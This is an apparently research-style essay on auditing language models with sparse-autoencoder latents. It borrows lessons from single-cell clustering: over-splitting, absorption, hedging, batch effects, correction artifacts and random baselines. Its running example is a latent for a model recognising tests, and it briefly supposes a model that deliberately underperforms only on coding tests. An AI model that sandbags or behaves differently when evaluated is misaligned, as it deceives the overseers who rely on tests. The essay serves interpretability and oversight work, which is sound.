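For any of these methods, $K$ has to include every latent that the auditor searched. If an auditor looks through 65,536 latents, picks the 89 most promising and tests them on the same prompts, $K$ should be 65,536. It can be 89 only if the auditor picked them on separate data. Using the larger number raises the e-value needed for a single acceptance from 1,780 to about 1.3 million, but the number of prompts needed grows much more slowly because winnings multiply from one prompt to the next. In the betting example, a latent that wins 80% of the time would pass 1,780 after about 41 prompts and 1.3 million after about 76.

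## Check whether the concept is a fragment or a blend

A latent can pass its checks on fresh data and still match its label poorly. It may be a fragment, which covers only part of the concept. For example, a latent labelled "recognises a test" might respond to multiple-choice tests and miss most others. Or it may be a blend, which responds to the concept but also to something that often accompanies it, such as the formal wording of tests. A latent with either fault can still have an AUROC of 0.8. Clusters of cells can have the same two faults, and biologists have developed several safeguards, mostly against splitting one cell type into several clusters.

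### Why clustering software splits a uniform population

If every cell in a sample has the same type and gene expression varies only by chance, the cells form one cloud with no gaps on a plot. The software still links each cell to its nearest neighbours, and Bioconductor's *Chapter 6 Clustering* points out that every cell always gets some links. These links are short, so none of them joins opposite sides of the cloud. But the Louvain algorithm compares the number of links inside a cluster with the number expected if links joined cells at random, however far apart. Half of a uniform cloud therefore has many more internal links than expected, so it looks like a cluster.

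The resolution setting, $\gamma$, controls how heavily the expected number counts. If the algorithm cuts the cloud into $k$ equal pieces, its score is

$$Q = 1 - c_k - \frac{\gamma}{k}$$

where $c_k$ is the share of links that run between pieces. The algorithm looks for the highest score. More pieces mean more cut links but a smaller penalty, $\gamma/k$. The table shows the scores for a cloud with plausible values of $c_k$.

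| Pieces | Links cut | Score at $\gamma = 0.1$ | Score at $\gamma = 0.8$ | Score at $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | **0.90** | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.85 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.78 | **0.60** | 0.30 |
| 8 | 35% | 0.64 | 0.55 | **0.40** |

The best number of clusters rises from one to four to eight, although the cells stay the same. DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues (2024) saw this happen with Seurat at its default resolution of 0.8 in *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing*. Seurat found four clusters in data they simulated from a single cell type. It also found four in data simulated from three types, because it split the largest type in two.

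Sant, Mucke and Corces (2024) write in *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data* that analysts often try several settings and keep the result that fits their intuition. This does little to prevent over-splitting when the analyst hopes to find a new cell type.

### Testing each split against a single population

Grabski, Street and Irizarry proposed a formal test in *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data* (2023). It checks whether one population could have produced each split. The blogger athenachy (2023), in *Significance Analysis for Clustering Single-Cell RNA-Sequencing Data*, works through the code:

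1. Arrange the cells in a tree of nested groups, and start at the top, where the tree divides all the cells in two.
2. Measure how much closer the cells are to the average of their own group than to the average of all the cells.
3. Simulate ten datasets from a single population with matching gene averages and correlations. Force each one into two groups and take the same measurement.
4. Keep the real split if its value is far above the simulated ones, then test the splits below it. Otherwise, treat the cells as one cluster.

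On example data with two known groups of 577 cells, the real split scored 3,542. The simulated splits averaged 975, with a standard deviation of 75, so a single population is not a credible explanation for the real score. The test becomes stricter further down the tree because there are more splits there, and so more chances of a false one.

Grabski and colleagues applied the test to published atlases of the human lung and the mouse cerebellum. They found several over-split clusters and recovered cell types that earlier experiments had confirmed. In a later comparison by Sant and colleagues, the test was one of only three methods out of 15 that consistently kept a single simulated population in one cluster. But it can merge cells that really differ. When Sant and colleagues ran it on a pool of 190 cancer cell lines, it put several of them into one cluster, and DenAdel and colleagues report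 that it found just one group in mouse aorta and one in mouse pancreas.

### Adding artificial genes

DenAdel and colleagues' own method, callback, adds fake genes to the dataset as a control. They renamed it recall in the journal version, *Artificial variables help to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA sequencing* (2025). It works as follows:

1. For each real gene, create a fake one whose counts have the same distribution but no connection to any cell type.
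2. Cluster the cells using the real and fake genes together.
3. For each pair of clusters, test every gene for a difference.
4. If the real genes separate a pair no better than the fake ones do, start again with fewer clusters. Stop when every pair passes.

Because the fake genes take part in the clustering, double dipping exaggerates their differences between clusters too. Real genes must show differences that exceed this inflated standard. ClusterDE uses simulated data in a similar way to decide which marker genes to trust, but callback also changes the clusters.

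In the simulations where Seurat had given wrong results, callback found the correct numbers of clusters, one and three. DenAdel and colleagues then compared callback with Grabski and colleagues' test and Sant and colleagues' CHOIR on 20 mouse tissues. Callback's clusters agreed best with the published cell types in 17 of the tissues. In limb muscle, which had six published cell types, callback found six clusters, Grabski and colleagues' test found eight and CHOIR found 16.

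Yet in Sant and colleagues' comparison, CHOIR was the only one of six methods to separate all 190 cell lines. Each team was testing its own method, and against a different reference. The mouse labels came from clusters curated by hand, and Sant and colleagues warn that such labels favour methods similar to the original analysis. Cell lines are a more reliable reference for detecting wrongly merged groups, but they can't show whether a split within a line is real.

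DenAdel and colleagues acknowledge that callback can miss types if it starts with too few clusters. It also does not account for batch effects and is poorly suited to gradual variation.

### Merging clusters until analyses agree

*Improving replicability in single-cell RNA-Seq cell type discovery with Dune* (Roux de Bézieux, Street and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that starts from several clusterings of the same cells, made with different algorithms or settings. At each step, Dune merges the two clusters within a single clustering whose merger most increases the average agreement between clusterings. It stops when no merger would increase that agreement.

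This works because two algorithms tend to split a uniform group in different places, but both put the boundary at a real gap. In one demonstration, two algorithms each divided data with nine true groups into 20 clusters, and merging with Dune brought both clusterings close to those nine.

Roux de Bézieux and colleagues compared Dune with two other ways of merging clusters on mouse brain and human pancreas data. Dune came first in all 18 comparisons of how well clusters from one dataset reappeared in another. They also found that analyses with more clusters had a smaller share of cells in clusters that reappeared. But agreement between clusterings is only useful if their errors differ. If every algorithm splits a group at the same artifact, Dune has no basis for merging the pieces.

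Biologists can also check for blends by testing whether a cluster contains further groups. *Phiclust* (Mircea, Hochane and colleagues, 2022) compares the variation inside a cluster with the variation that mathematical theory predicts for random noise. It gives the cluster a score, which is 0 if noise could account for all the variation, so that there is no reason to split the cluster further, and near 1 if the cluster contains clearly separable groups.

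### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Dictionary size in an SAE works much like a resolution setting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes an early example with base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A small SAE had one latent for base64 text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It can be harmless if the auditor finds all the pieces, and for some questions the pieces are more useful than the whole.

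Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent is inactive in some cases that fit its label because a more specific latent is active instead and also supplies the general concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in Gemma 2 2B that was active on most words starting with S but inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word. A latent for "short" in its various forms was active instead. Its decoder vector pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of the concept. When the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of this latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect on the spelling task.

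Absorption happens because it lowers the SAE's loss. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. If each has its own latent, the word "short" activates both at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. This cuts the sparsity penalty for "short" by 29% and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged, as long as the general "starts with S" latent stays inactive on that word. Training therefore favours absorption whenever one concept always comes with another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

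A smaller dictionary creates a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (*Feature Hedging*, 2025) call hedging. When an SAE has too few latents for two correlated concepts, it mixes some of one into the latent for the other. In one of their artificial examples, an SAE with a single latent has to represent two concepts. The first occurs alone 30% of the time, both occur together 10% of the time, and the second never occurs alone. A latent for the first concept alone would leave an average squared error of 0.100. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards the second reduces the error to 0.070, so training pushes the latent towards the blend. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the blended latent is active no more often than the pure one.

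To look for hedging in language models, researchers added 64 latents to existing SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had been a blend, its decoder vector should shift as a new latent takes over part of its content. They compared these shifts with shifts along random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained at 65,536, the largest size they tested. In a separate test, they added a single latent, which came to represent stylesheet files in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this content responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to such files.

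Larger dictionaries tend to have more absorption and smaller ones more hedging, so an auditor can't avoid both problems by choosing the right size. "Matryoshka" SAEs reduce absorption by making smaller groups of latents, taken from the start of the list, reconstruct the activations on their own. But each of these groups acts like a small SAE, so it hedges more. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso got better results on several measures by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss, though they do not expect this to remove either problem completely.

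### Are latents basic units?

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a model's basic concepts, in which case a large enough dictionary would contain all of them and none would divide further. They added latents from larger SAEs for GPT-2 small, one at a time, to smaller ones. Some latents improved the reconstruction, which means that the smaller SAE had missed something. Others made it worse because they repeated information the smaller SAE already captured.

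Testing every combination of latents would have taken too much computing, so the researchers sorted them by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Latents in the larger SAE tended to add something new if their highest similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no close match in an SAE half its size.

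To test whether latents can be divided further, researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE represented each vector as a combination of about four parts from a list of 2,304. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

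This is good evidence that many latents are combinations. However, the parts do not fully describe the latents, because the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. The parts also may not be the model's own basic concepts, since they come from another SAE whose size the researchers chose.

Combinations also complicate the analogy with over-splitting, because a latent can have several parents, while a cluster of cells usually has one. Suppose a small SAE has three latents for colours and three for shapes. A larger one might have nine, one for each coloured shape, because "blue square" then needs one active latent instead of two. That latent is a fragment of both "blue" and "square".

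### A procedure for checking a candidate

These results suggest four checks. Each needs labelled texts that the auditor did not use to choose the latents.

1. **Train several dictionary sizes.** Use the same layer, training text and approximate sparsity, and make each dictionary about four times as large as the last. For Gemma 2 2B, public SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents already exist.

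2. **Trace the candidate's parents and children.** Calculate the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and every decoder vector in the other dictionaries. Close matches in a smaller dictionary are possible parents, and close matches in a larger one are possible children. Leask and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2 small but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, so a cut-off from one model may not suit another. Check the matches by seeing whether the latents are active on the same texts. Children with unrelated meanings suggest that the candidate is a blend.

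3. **Test whether merging siblings loses predictive power.** Siblings are latents that share a parent. First, train a probe that uses only the candidate's strength, then add a sibling. Chanin and colleagues treat a rise of more than 0.03 in the F1 score as a sign of splitting. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.) Next, replace the separate strengths with their sum. If predictions on fresh texts are just as good, treat the siblings as one concept.

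4. **Search for silent exceptions.** Train a probe for the concept on the full activations. Collect the texts that it classifies correctly but on which the candidate and its siblings are all inactive. If a more specific latent is active on them, remove it and see whether the model loses the concept. If so, the specific latent has probably absorbed it.

The third check resembles callback's rule that a split has to explain more than chance would, but its result depends on what the auditor predicts. Suppose one sibling responds to coding tests and the other to multiple-choice tests. Merging them may lose nothing when the auditor predicts whether a text is a test. But if the model underperforms on purpose only on coding tests, merging them would lose a lot when the auditor predicts whether it will do that.

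The fourth check will miss some exceptions. Chanin and colleagues count a case as absorption only if one specific latent has a much larger effect than any other, so they miss cases where several latents produce the effect together or the general latent is weakly active. Their method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, because by then the model has copied the information from the word itself to a later token. A probe that tracks formal wording instead of tests will also produce false exceptions.

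### What each error does to an audit

The table shows how each problem might affect an audit of whether a model recognises tests. The examples are hypothetical.

| Problem | What the SAE contains | Error in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | One latent for multiple-choice tests and another for coding tests | An auditor who has found only one of them misses half the tests |
| Absorption | A general test latent that is inactive on a famous benchmark with its own latent | The auditor misses a test that the model may know especially well |
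| Hedging | A test latent that includes some formal writing | The auditor reports test recognition in formal conversations with real users |

If a latent captures only a fragment of a concept, its inactivity doesn't show that the concept is absent. The latent may be inactive throughout a set of suspicious transcripts even though the model represented them as tests through a sibling latent, which captures another part of the same concept. Removing the fragment can mislead in the same way, because the sibling may sustain the behaviour.

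Blends do the most damage when the concept is rare. Suppose a model mistakes 1,000 of 100,000 real conversations for tests. A latent that blends "this is a test" with formality is active on all 1,000, but also on 5% of the other 99,000 because those conversations are formal. That adds 4,950 false alarms, so only about 17% of the latent's activations are correct. An auditor who read only a few transcripts where the latent is most active might not notice the false alarms.

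If the auditor needs to catch every case, a single latent may not be enough. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling experiments, no SAE's best latents performed as well as the probes. A group of related latents, or a probe trained to detect the concept, may cover it better.

### Choosing the level of detail

There may be no correct level of detail. Roux de Bézieux and colleagues argue that cell types form a hierarchy, so it makes little sense to look for one optimal number of clusters. For example, brain cells divide into neurons and other cells, neurons divide by the chemical they release, and so on. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

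The audit question should determine how broad the concept needs to be. An auditor who wants to know whether the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test needs a concept that covers tests of every kind. A latent specific to one benchmark is better for checking whether the model has memorised that benchmark. The auditor should state the chosen breadth in the claim before running any tests.

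This reply works for feature splitting, where each piece is a reasonable concept at its own level, but not for absorption or hedging. "Starts with S, except for *short*" is not a finer or coarser version of "starts with S", and nobody would choose it to answer an audit question. An auditor who finds exceptions like this has to add the missing latents or narrow the claim.

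## Rule out artifacts of the data and the tool

A latent can have the right breadth for an audit, but its pattern may still come from how someone collected the texts or from the SAE that produced it. Fresh data won't reveal the error if it has the same fault as the old data. Biologists have faced several versions of this problem, and two of their disputes show how hard it can be to resolve.

### Three sources of false cell types

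Batch effects from a laboratory's schedule can look like biological differences. Suppose a laboratory processes all its patients' samples on Monday and all its healthy donors' samples on Tuesday. If Monday's samples sat longer at room temperature, their cells will have switched on stress genes, and the software may put them in a separate cluster that looks like a cell type found only in patients. Correction software can't fix this, because the disease and the day always go together. The laboratory should have processed some samples from each group on both days.

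Stray RNA comes from cells that burst while the laboratory breaks up the tissue. Their transcripts drift into other cells' droplets and get the same barcode as the cell inside. In a sample with many burst red blood cells, all the other cells may seem to make a little haemoglobin. One way to recognise stray RNA is to look for the same transcripts in droplets that contain no cell.

When two cells share a droplet, the software records them as one cell with the features of both. These doublets can form a convincing cluster. Suppose 60% of the cells in a sample are T cells and 10% are B cells, and 5% of the occupied droplets hold two random cells. Then 12% of the doublets will contain a T cell and a B cell ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.1$). Among 10,000 occupied droplets, 60 will therefore look like single cells with the markers of both types.

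### The lymphocyte with two receptors

T cells and B cells are immune cells that recognise specific targets, and each normally has its own kind of receptor. In 2019, Ahmed and colleagues described a cell with both kinds in *A Public BCR Present in a Unique Dual-Receptor-Expressing Lymphocyte*. In people with type 1 diabetes, an autoimmune disease, one B-cell receptor sequence, which the team called clone-x, predominated among these hybrid cells. This was surprising because B cells assemble their receptor genes largely at random, so unrelated people rarely share a sequence. A fragment of clone-x also strongly activated T cells from patients, but not from healthy people. The single-cell RNA data covered 34 hybrid cells, all from one patient, according to Pluto Bioinformatics' dataset record, *GSE129112*.

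Japp and colleagues (*TCR+/BCR+ dual-expressing cells*, 2021) tried to reproduce these findings. They used flow cytometry, which identifies cells by the fluorescent antibodies that stick to them, and detected cells with both receptors. But these cells were no more common in patients than in other people, and the team found neither clone-x nor any similar sequence.

The original team objected in *A reply to "TCR+/BCR+ dual-expressing cells"* (2021) that Japp and colleagues had not followed the original methods and, when they did, got conflicting results at two sites. The original team also found sequences similar to clone-x in Japp and colleagues' data, and objected that the paper gave no evidence of how pure the sorted hybrid cells were. Japp and colleagues had described their assay as identical to the original, so the teams disagree about whether they ran the same experiment.

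Purity matters because a T cell stuck to a B cell, called a doublet, also carries both receptors. The original team's protocol, *Detection, sorting, and immortalization of dual expresser lymphocytes* (Ahmed, Ananth and colleagues, 2021), excludes cells with high levels of two T-cell markers, which the team believes are mostly doublets. The team also runs some of the sorted cells through the machine again, since doublets usually fall apart by then. Even so, the sorted hybrid cells are generally only 70–90% pure, compared with 99% for ordinary T and B cells, so a receptor sequence from such a sample could have come from an ordinary B cell. The team treats rearranged genes for both receptors as confirmation that the sorted cells are hybrids, but a sample of doublets would pass that check too.

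A third group also found no link between the number of hybrid cells and diabetes (Bhattacharjee, Tresoldi and colleagues, 2021, *Despite no evidence of a T1D-specific clonotype*). But T cells from 10 of 19 patients responded to the clone-x fragment, compared with 1 of 7 people without diabetes. If the two groups were equally likely to respond, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 9% of the time. The group also isolated some of the responding T cells, sequenced their receptors and confirmed that these receptors recognised the fragment. The fragment may therefore matter in diabetes even if the hybrid cells do not. One review, *Insights From Single Cell RNA Sequencing Into the Immunology of Type 1 Diabetes*, calls the work controversial, while a more recent one, *Proportion, Function, and Generation of Dual Receptor Lymphocytes*, still treats a link with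 diabetes as possible.

### Plasmablasts and neutrophils in severe COVID-19

The other dispute is about how analysts correct their data. Plasmablasts are antibody-producing cells that develop from B cells. Neutrophils, which swallow and kill microbes, come from a separate branch of blood cell development. In 2020, Wilk and colleagues studied blood from seven patients hospitalized with COVID-19. On a two-dimensional map that groups cells by similar gene expression, developing neutrophils formed a continuous bridge with the plasmablasts. The team suggested that plasmablasts might be turning into neutrophils.

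Alquicira‐Hernandez, Powell and Phan reran the analysis in *No evidence that plasmablasts transdifferentiate into developing neutrophils in severe COVID‐19 disease* (2021) and traced the bridge to variables that Wilk and colleagues had regressed out. To regress out a variable, an analyst fits a line that predicts each gene's expression from it, then keeps only what the line doesn't explain. Wilk and colleagues had done this for the number of transcripts in each cell, the number of active genes, and several measures of mitochondrial and ribosomal RNA. But their software had already adjusted for the number of transcripts, and the number of active genes was almost the same variable, with a correlation of 0.92. When Alquicira‐Hernandez and colleagues regressed out only the mitochondrial genes, or only the mitochondrial and ribosomal genes, the bridge broke up.

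Alquicira-Hernandez and colleagues also combined the data with 99,049 cells from another COVID-19 study. The developing neutrophils then lay next to immature neutrophils instead of plasmablasts. Cell division may explain the original bridge, since the developing neutrophils and plasmablasts both included many dividing cells. When the researchers regressed out the cell-division genes, these two groups separated.

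The original team replied that they had offered the idea only as a hypothesis and had not based it mainly on the map. Their main evidence was RNA velocity, which compares unprocessed and processed transcripts to estimate which genes are becoming more or less active. This analysis showed plasmablasts changing into neutrophils with either team's corrections. The original team also redrew the map with 24 combinations of settings, and the two groups stayed close in the vast majority of the maps. Other dividing cells in the same data did not lie near the plasmablasts, which suggests that cell division was not the whole explanation.

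The reanalysis does not settle the question, because it also depends on corrections. Regressing out cell division is a choice, just like regressing out the number of transcripts, and software that combines datasets aligns cells that look similar. RNA velocity is not fully independent evidence either, because it uses transcripts from the same cells. Both teams recommend a test that doesn't involve RNA. B cells permanently rearrange the DNA of their receptor genes, so a neutrophil that had once been a plasmablast would still carry the rearranged DNA.

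Later work has not confirmed the change from plasmablast to neutrophil. The original team found developing neutrophils in 17 more patients, which supports the cells' existence but does not show where they came from. In *Bipotential B-neutrophil progenitors are present in human and mouse bone marrow*, Shahbaz, Perez Rosero and colleagues (2024) found active B-cell genes in neutrophils from patients with severe COVID-19. They propose that some early precursors can become either B cells or neutrophils, but plasmablasts appear much later in B-cell development.

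Shahbaz and colleagues also criticise an earlier team for dismissing such genes as contamination. That team had used software that identifies B-cell contamination by the activity of B-cell genes, so it would also classify real hybrid cells, if they existed, as contamination. A correction can therefore hide a real pattern as well as create a false one.

### How a correction creates a difference

A short calculation shows how regressing out a variable can produce a pattern from nothing. Let $G$ be a gene's expression, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $T$ be the cell type, coded as $+1$ for half the cells and $-1$ for the rest. The gene has nothing to do with the type. The total number of transcripts, $N$, depends on both, because it includes this gene's transcripts and because one type of cell is larger. In suitable units,

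$$N = G + T$$

The best line for predicting $G$ from $N$ has a slope of $\operatorname{cov}(G,N)/\operatorname{var}(N) = 1/2$. Regressing out $N$ leaves

$$G - \tfrac{1}{2}N = \tfrac{1}{2}(G - T)$$

The corrected expression averages −0.5 in one type and +0.5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each. The two types are now two standard deviations apart on a gene whose expression did not differ between them before the correction.

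An auditor can make the same mistake with a latent. Suppose the latent has nothing to do with tests, but the model writes longer answers when the latent is active and also when the prompt is a test. If the auditor regresses out answer length, the latent will appear to be less active on tests. It is safer to correct only for what the model can't influence, such as the length or language of the prompt. The auditor should also report the uncorrected result, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the correction.

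### Batch effects in text

Collections of text have their own batch effects. The table lists six factors that could make a latent seem specific to tests.

| Factor | How it could mislead an auditor |
|---|---|
| Prompt template | Benchmark questions share stock phrases, such as "Answer with A, B, C or D" |
| Token position | The question comes early in a benchmark prompt but late in a long chat |
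| Language | The benchmarks are in English and the chats are in many languages |
| Topic | The benchmarks are mostly about maths and science |
| Text length | A longer text gives the latent more chances to be active |
| Source | All the texts from one website share its formatting |

Differences in text length can create a misleading association. If a latent activates at random on one token in 1,000, it will activate at least once in about 10% of 100-token texts and 86% of 2,000-token texts. An auditor who compares long benchmark prompts with short chats, and counts a text as positive if the latent activates anywhere in it, will find a strong association between the latent and benchmark prompts even though the latent is noise.

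Stray RNA and doublets have looser counterparts in language models. A model carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a mention of an evaluation in the developer's instructions can affect activations throughout the conversation. Unlike stray RNA, this is part of how the model works, but it could lead an auditor to wrongly attribute the latent's activity to the user's message. The counterpart of a doublet is a sequence that contains two unrelated documents, because researchers sometimes pack short texts together to save computing time. A latent's top passages may then seem to connect two topics that appeared together only by chance.

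### A crossed design

As with the laboratory that processed patients and healthy donors on different days, the remedy is to balance each factor in advance rather than correct for it afterwards. In a crossed design, tests and other texts appear with every combination of the factors. For example, the same question can appear in a benchmark template or a chat message, before or after some filler, in English or Turkish. Two versions of each of the six factors, for both tests and other texts, give $2^7 = 128$ kinds of text, and the auditor writes several of each.

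The table gives invented results for the latent that seems to recognise tests. Each number is the latent's highest activation in a text, averaged across texts. Each cell gives one number for the first version of the factor and one for the second, averaged over all the other factors.

| Factor | Tests | Other texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template (benchmark / chat) | 8.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 |
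| Position (before / after filler) | 5.6 / 5.4 | 3.6 / 3.4 | 2.0 / 2.0 |
| Language (English / Turkish) | 7.4 / 3.6 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.9 / 0.1 |
| Topic (maths / cooking) | 6.0 / 5.0 | 4.0 / 3.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 |
| Length (50 / 500 words of filler) | 5.4 / 5.6 | 3.4 / 3.6 | 2.0 / 2.0 |
| Source (published / newly written) | 5.9 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 3.7 | 2.6 / 1.4 |

An auditor who compared only benchmark-style tests with ordinary chats would find a difference of 7.0 ($8.0 - 1.0$). The first row shows that 5.0 of this comes from the template and only 2.0 from whether the text is a test. The latent also barely distinguishes tests from other texts in Turkish, so any claim about it should be limited to English. It distinguishes them better in published texts than in new ones, perhaps because the model saw some of the published tests in training.

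The average over both languages would have hidden the failure in Turkish, so an auditor should calculate the AUROC separately for each version of each factor and report the lowest value as well as the average. If 128 kinds of text are too many, a well-chosen set of 16 can estimate the average effect of every factor, but it can't reliably show which factors change the latent's response to tests.

The comparison with biology is imperfect because a model can read the template and may reasonably take it as a sign of a test, while a cell can't detect which day the laboratory processed it. The high score of 6.0 for other texts in a benchmark template could therefore mean that the latent tracks the template, or that the model mistook those texts for tests. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor can add a sentence saying that a student copied the question from a worksheet. If the model then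 says that the text isn't a test but the latent stays just as active, the latent is probably tracking the template.

Some factors can't be fully crossed. Logs of real use contain few or no tests, so an auditor can't collect equal numbers of tests and other texts from them. If all the tests come from one source and all the other texts from another, statistical adjustment, such as the ComBat-style procedure that Li and colleagues used on their evaluation-awareness scores, can't separate the concept from the source. The auditor then has to write imitations of real conversations and state that the result depends on how realistic they are.

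### What random directions can score

Even with perfectly balanced texts, the tool can produce a good score when it hasn't found anything. A null baseline measures how good that score can be. The simplest one is to replace the SAE's dictionary with random directions, pick the best of them, and test it the same way as the candidate.

The score can be surprisingly high. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction usually has a cosine similarity close to zero with any given concept. But the best of 73,728 random directions will have a similarity of about 0.09. Suppose tests and other texts are ten standard deviations apart along the model's true direction for the concept, and the activations vary equally in every direction. Along the best random direction, they will be about 0.9 standard deviations apart. For two normal distributions that are $d$ standard deviations apart,

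$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. With $d = 0.9$, the AUROC is about 0.74. Fresh texts will not lower it, because the direction really does separate the two groups a little. A limit of 0.7, like the one suggested earlier for testing a label, would let this direction through.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so an auditor should measure the null score on random directions instead of calculating it. These directions should have the same overall pattern of variation as the activations, and their number should match the number of latents searched. Comparing latents from SAEs with different seeds requires a similar null value.

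### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built more demanding baselines by training SAEs with some parts fixed at, or held close to, their random starting values. They made three versions:

- With a **frozen decoder**, the directions that the latents add are random, and the SAE learns only when to use them.
- With a **frozen encoder**, the detectors are random, and the SAE learns their thresholds and the directions.
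- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

In their tests on artificial data, three of the four SAE designs had missed more than 90% of the true directions, which already gave them reason to doubt that a good reconstruction means a good dictionary. Making the test easier, by having every concept occur equally often, helped only TopK, which recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200.

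They then compared the frozen SAEs with fully trained ones on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. To test interpretability, language models labelled 200 random latents from each SAE and scored the labels in the usual way. Accuracy was 0.87 with frozen parts and 0.90 with full training. The probing test picked the best latent for a concept, such as sentiment or programming language, and measured how well it classified new texts. The causal editing test checked whether changing latents could make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still giving French as the city's language. The table shows the results for one SAE design, BatchTopK.

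| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best frozen SAE on each test scored close to the fully trained one (0.69 against 0.72 on probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on editing), but a different frozen SAE was best on each. The one with a frozen decoder did best on probing but much worse on editing. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. So training helps, but a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

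The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept that was perpendicular to the starting point, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions reaches only 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a particular concept, but a latent at 0.6 could still be useful. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which cuts the possible similarity to about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and probing accuracy to 0.64, so much of the performance remains even when the directions stay close to random.

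The completely frozen versions also learn something, because each freezes only half of the SAE and trains the other half. When the decoder is frozen, for example, the encoder can still learn to detect a concept. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7 for interpretability. An auditor who picks one well-labelled latent from a large dictionary could therefore have found something similar in an SAE with random detectors.

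### SAEs trained on untrained models

Researchers can also randomise the language model itself. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs find features even in language models with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues list this finding among the known limitations of SAEs.

This can happen because the text has structure even when the model is untrained. An untrained model still represents each token by its own vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for a word, a punctuation mark or the "A)" that introduces an answer. Such a latent might separate multiple-choice benchmarks from chats very well, even though the model has no concept of a test.

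To use this baseline, the auditor trains an SAE on the same layer of a randomised copy of the model, finds the latent that best detects tests, and scores it on the same texts as the candidate. If this latent scores as well as the candidate, surface features of the texts could explain the candidate's score. The candidate might still represent something deeper, but to show that, the auditor needs harder texts, such as tests and non-tests that use the same words.

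### The reliability of SAE benchmarks

Results like those of Korznikov and colleagues are only as reliable as the benchmarks behind them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection. He scored the same SAE repeatedly with different seeds to see how much the result varied, compared scores with the true quality of artificial SAEs, and checked whether each measure could distinguish versions of an SAE from different stages of training.

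Two measures failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin recommends against using them. Targeted Probe Perturbation tests whether removing a concept's latents harms detection of that concept more than detection of other concepts. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether removing latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue, such as gender when it predicts a profession. Both seem to provide evidence an auditor would want, so their failure is a reason to be careful with published scores.

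The other measures were noisier than researchers had assumed. A version of probing called sae-probes was the most reliable, but it was still poor at distinguishing variants of the same SAE design. The comparison with frozen SAEs is also affected by noise. On probing, the trained SAE scored 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.03 across three seeds, which is as large as its lead over the frozen decoder. With this much noise, the benchmark can't establish which SAE is better, so a small gap isn't evidence that they are equally good.

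### From a dictionary to a single latent

These results are about whole dictionaries and the scores used to compare them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. A poor dictionary can contain an excellent latent, and a dictionary with a high benchmark score can contain many bad ones, so no one can defend a latent by citing its SAE's benchmark results or dismiss it by citing the frozen baselines.

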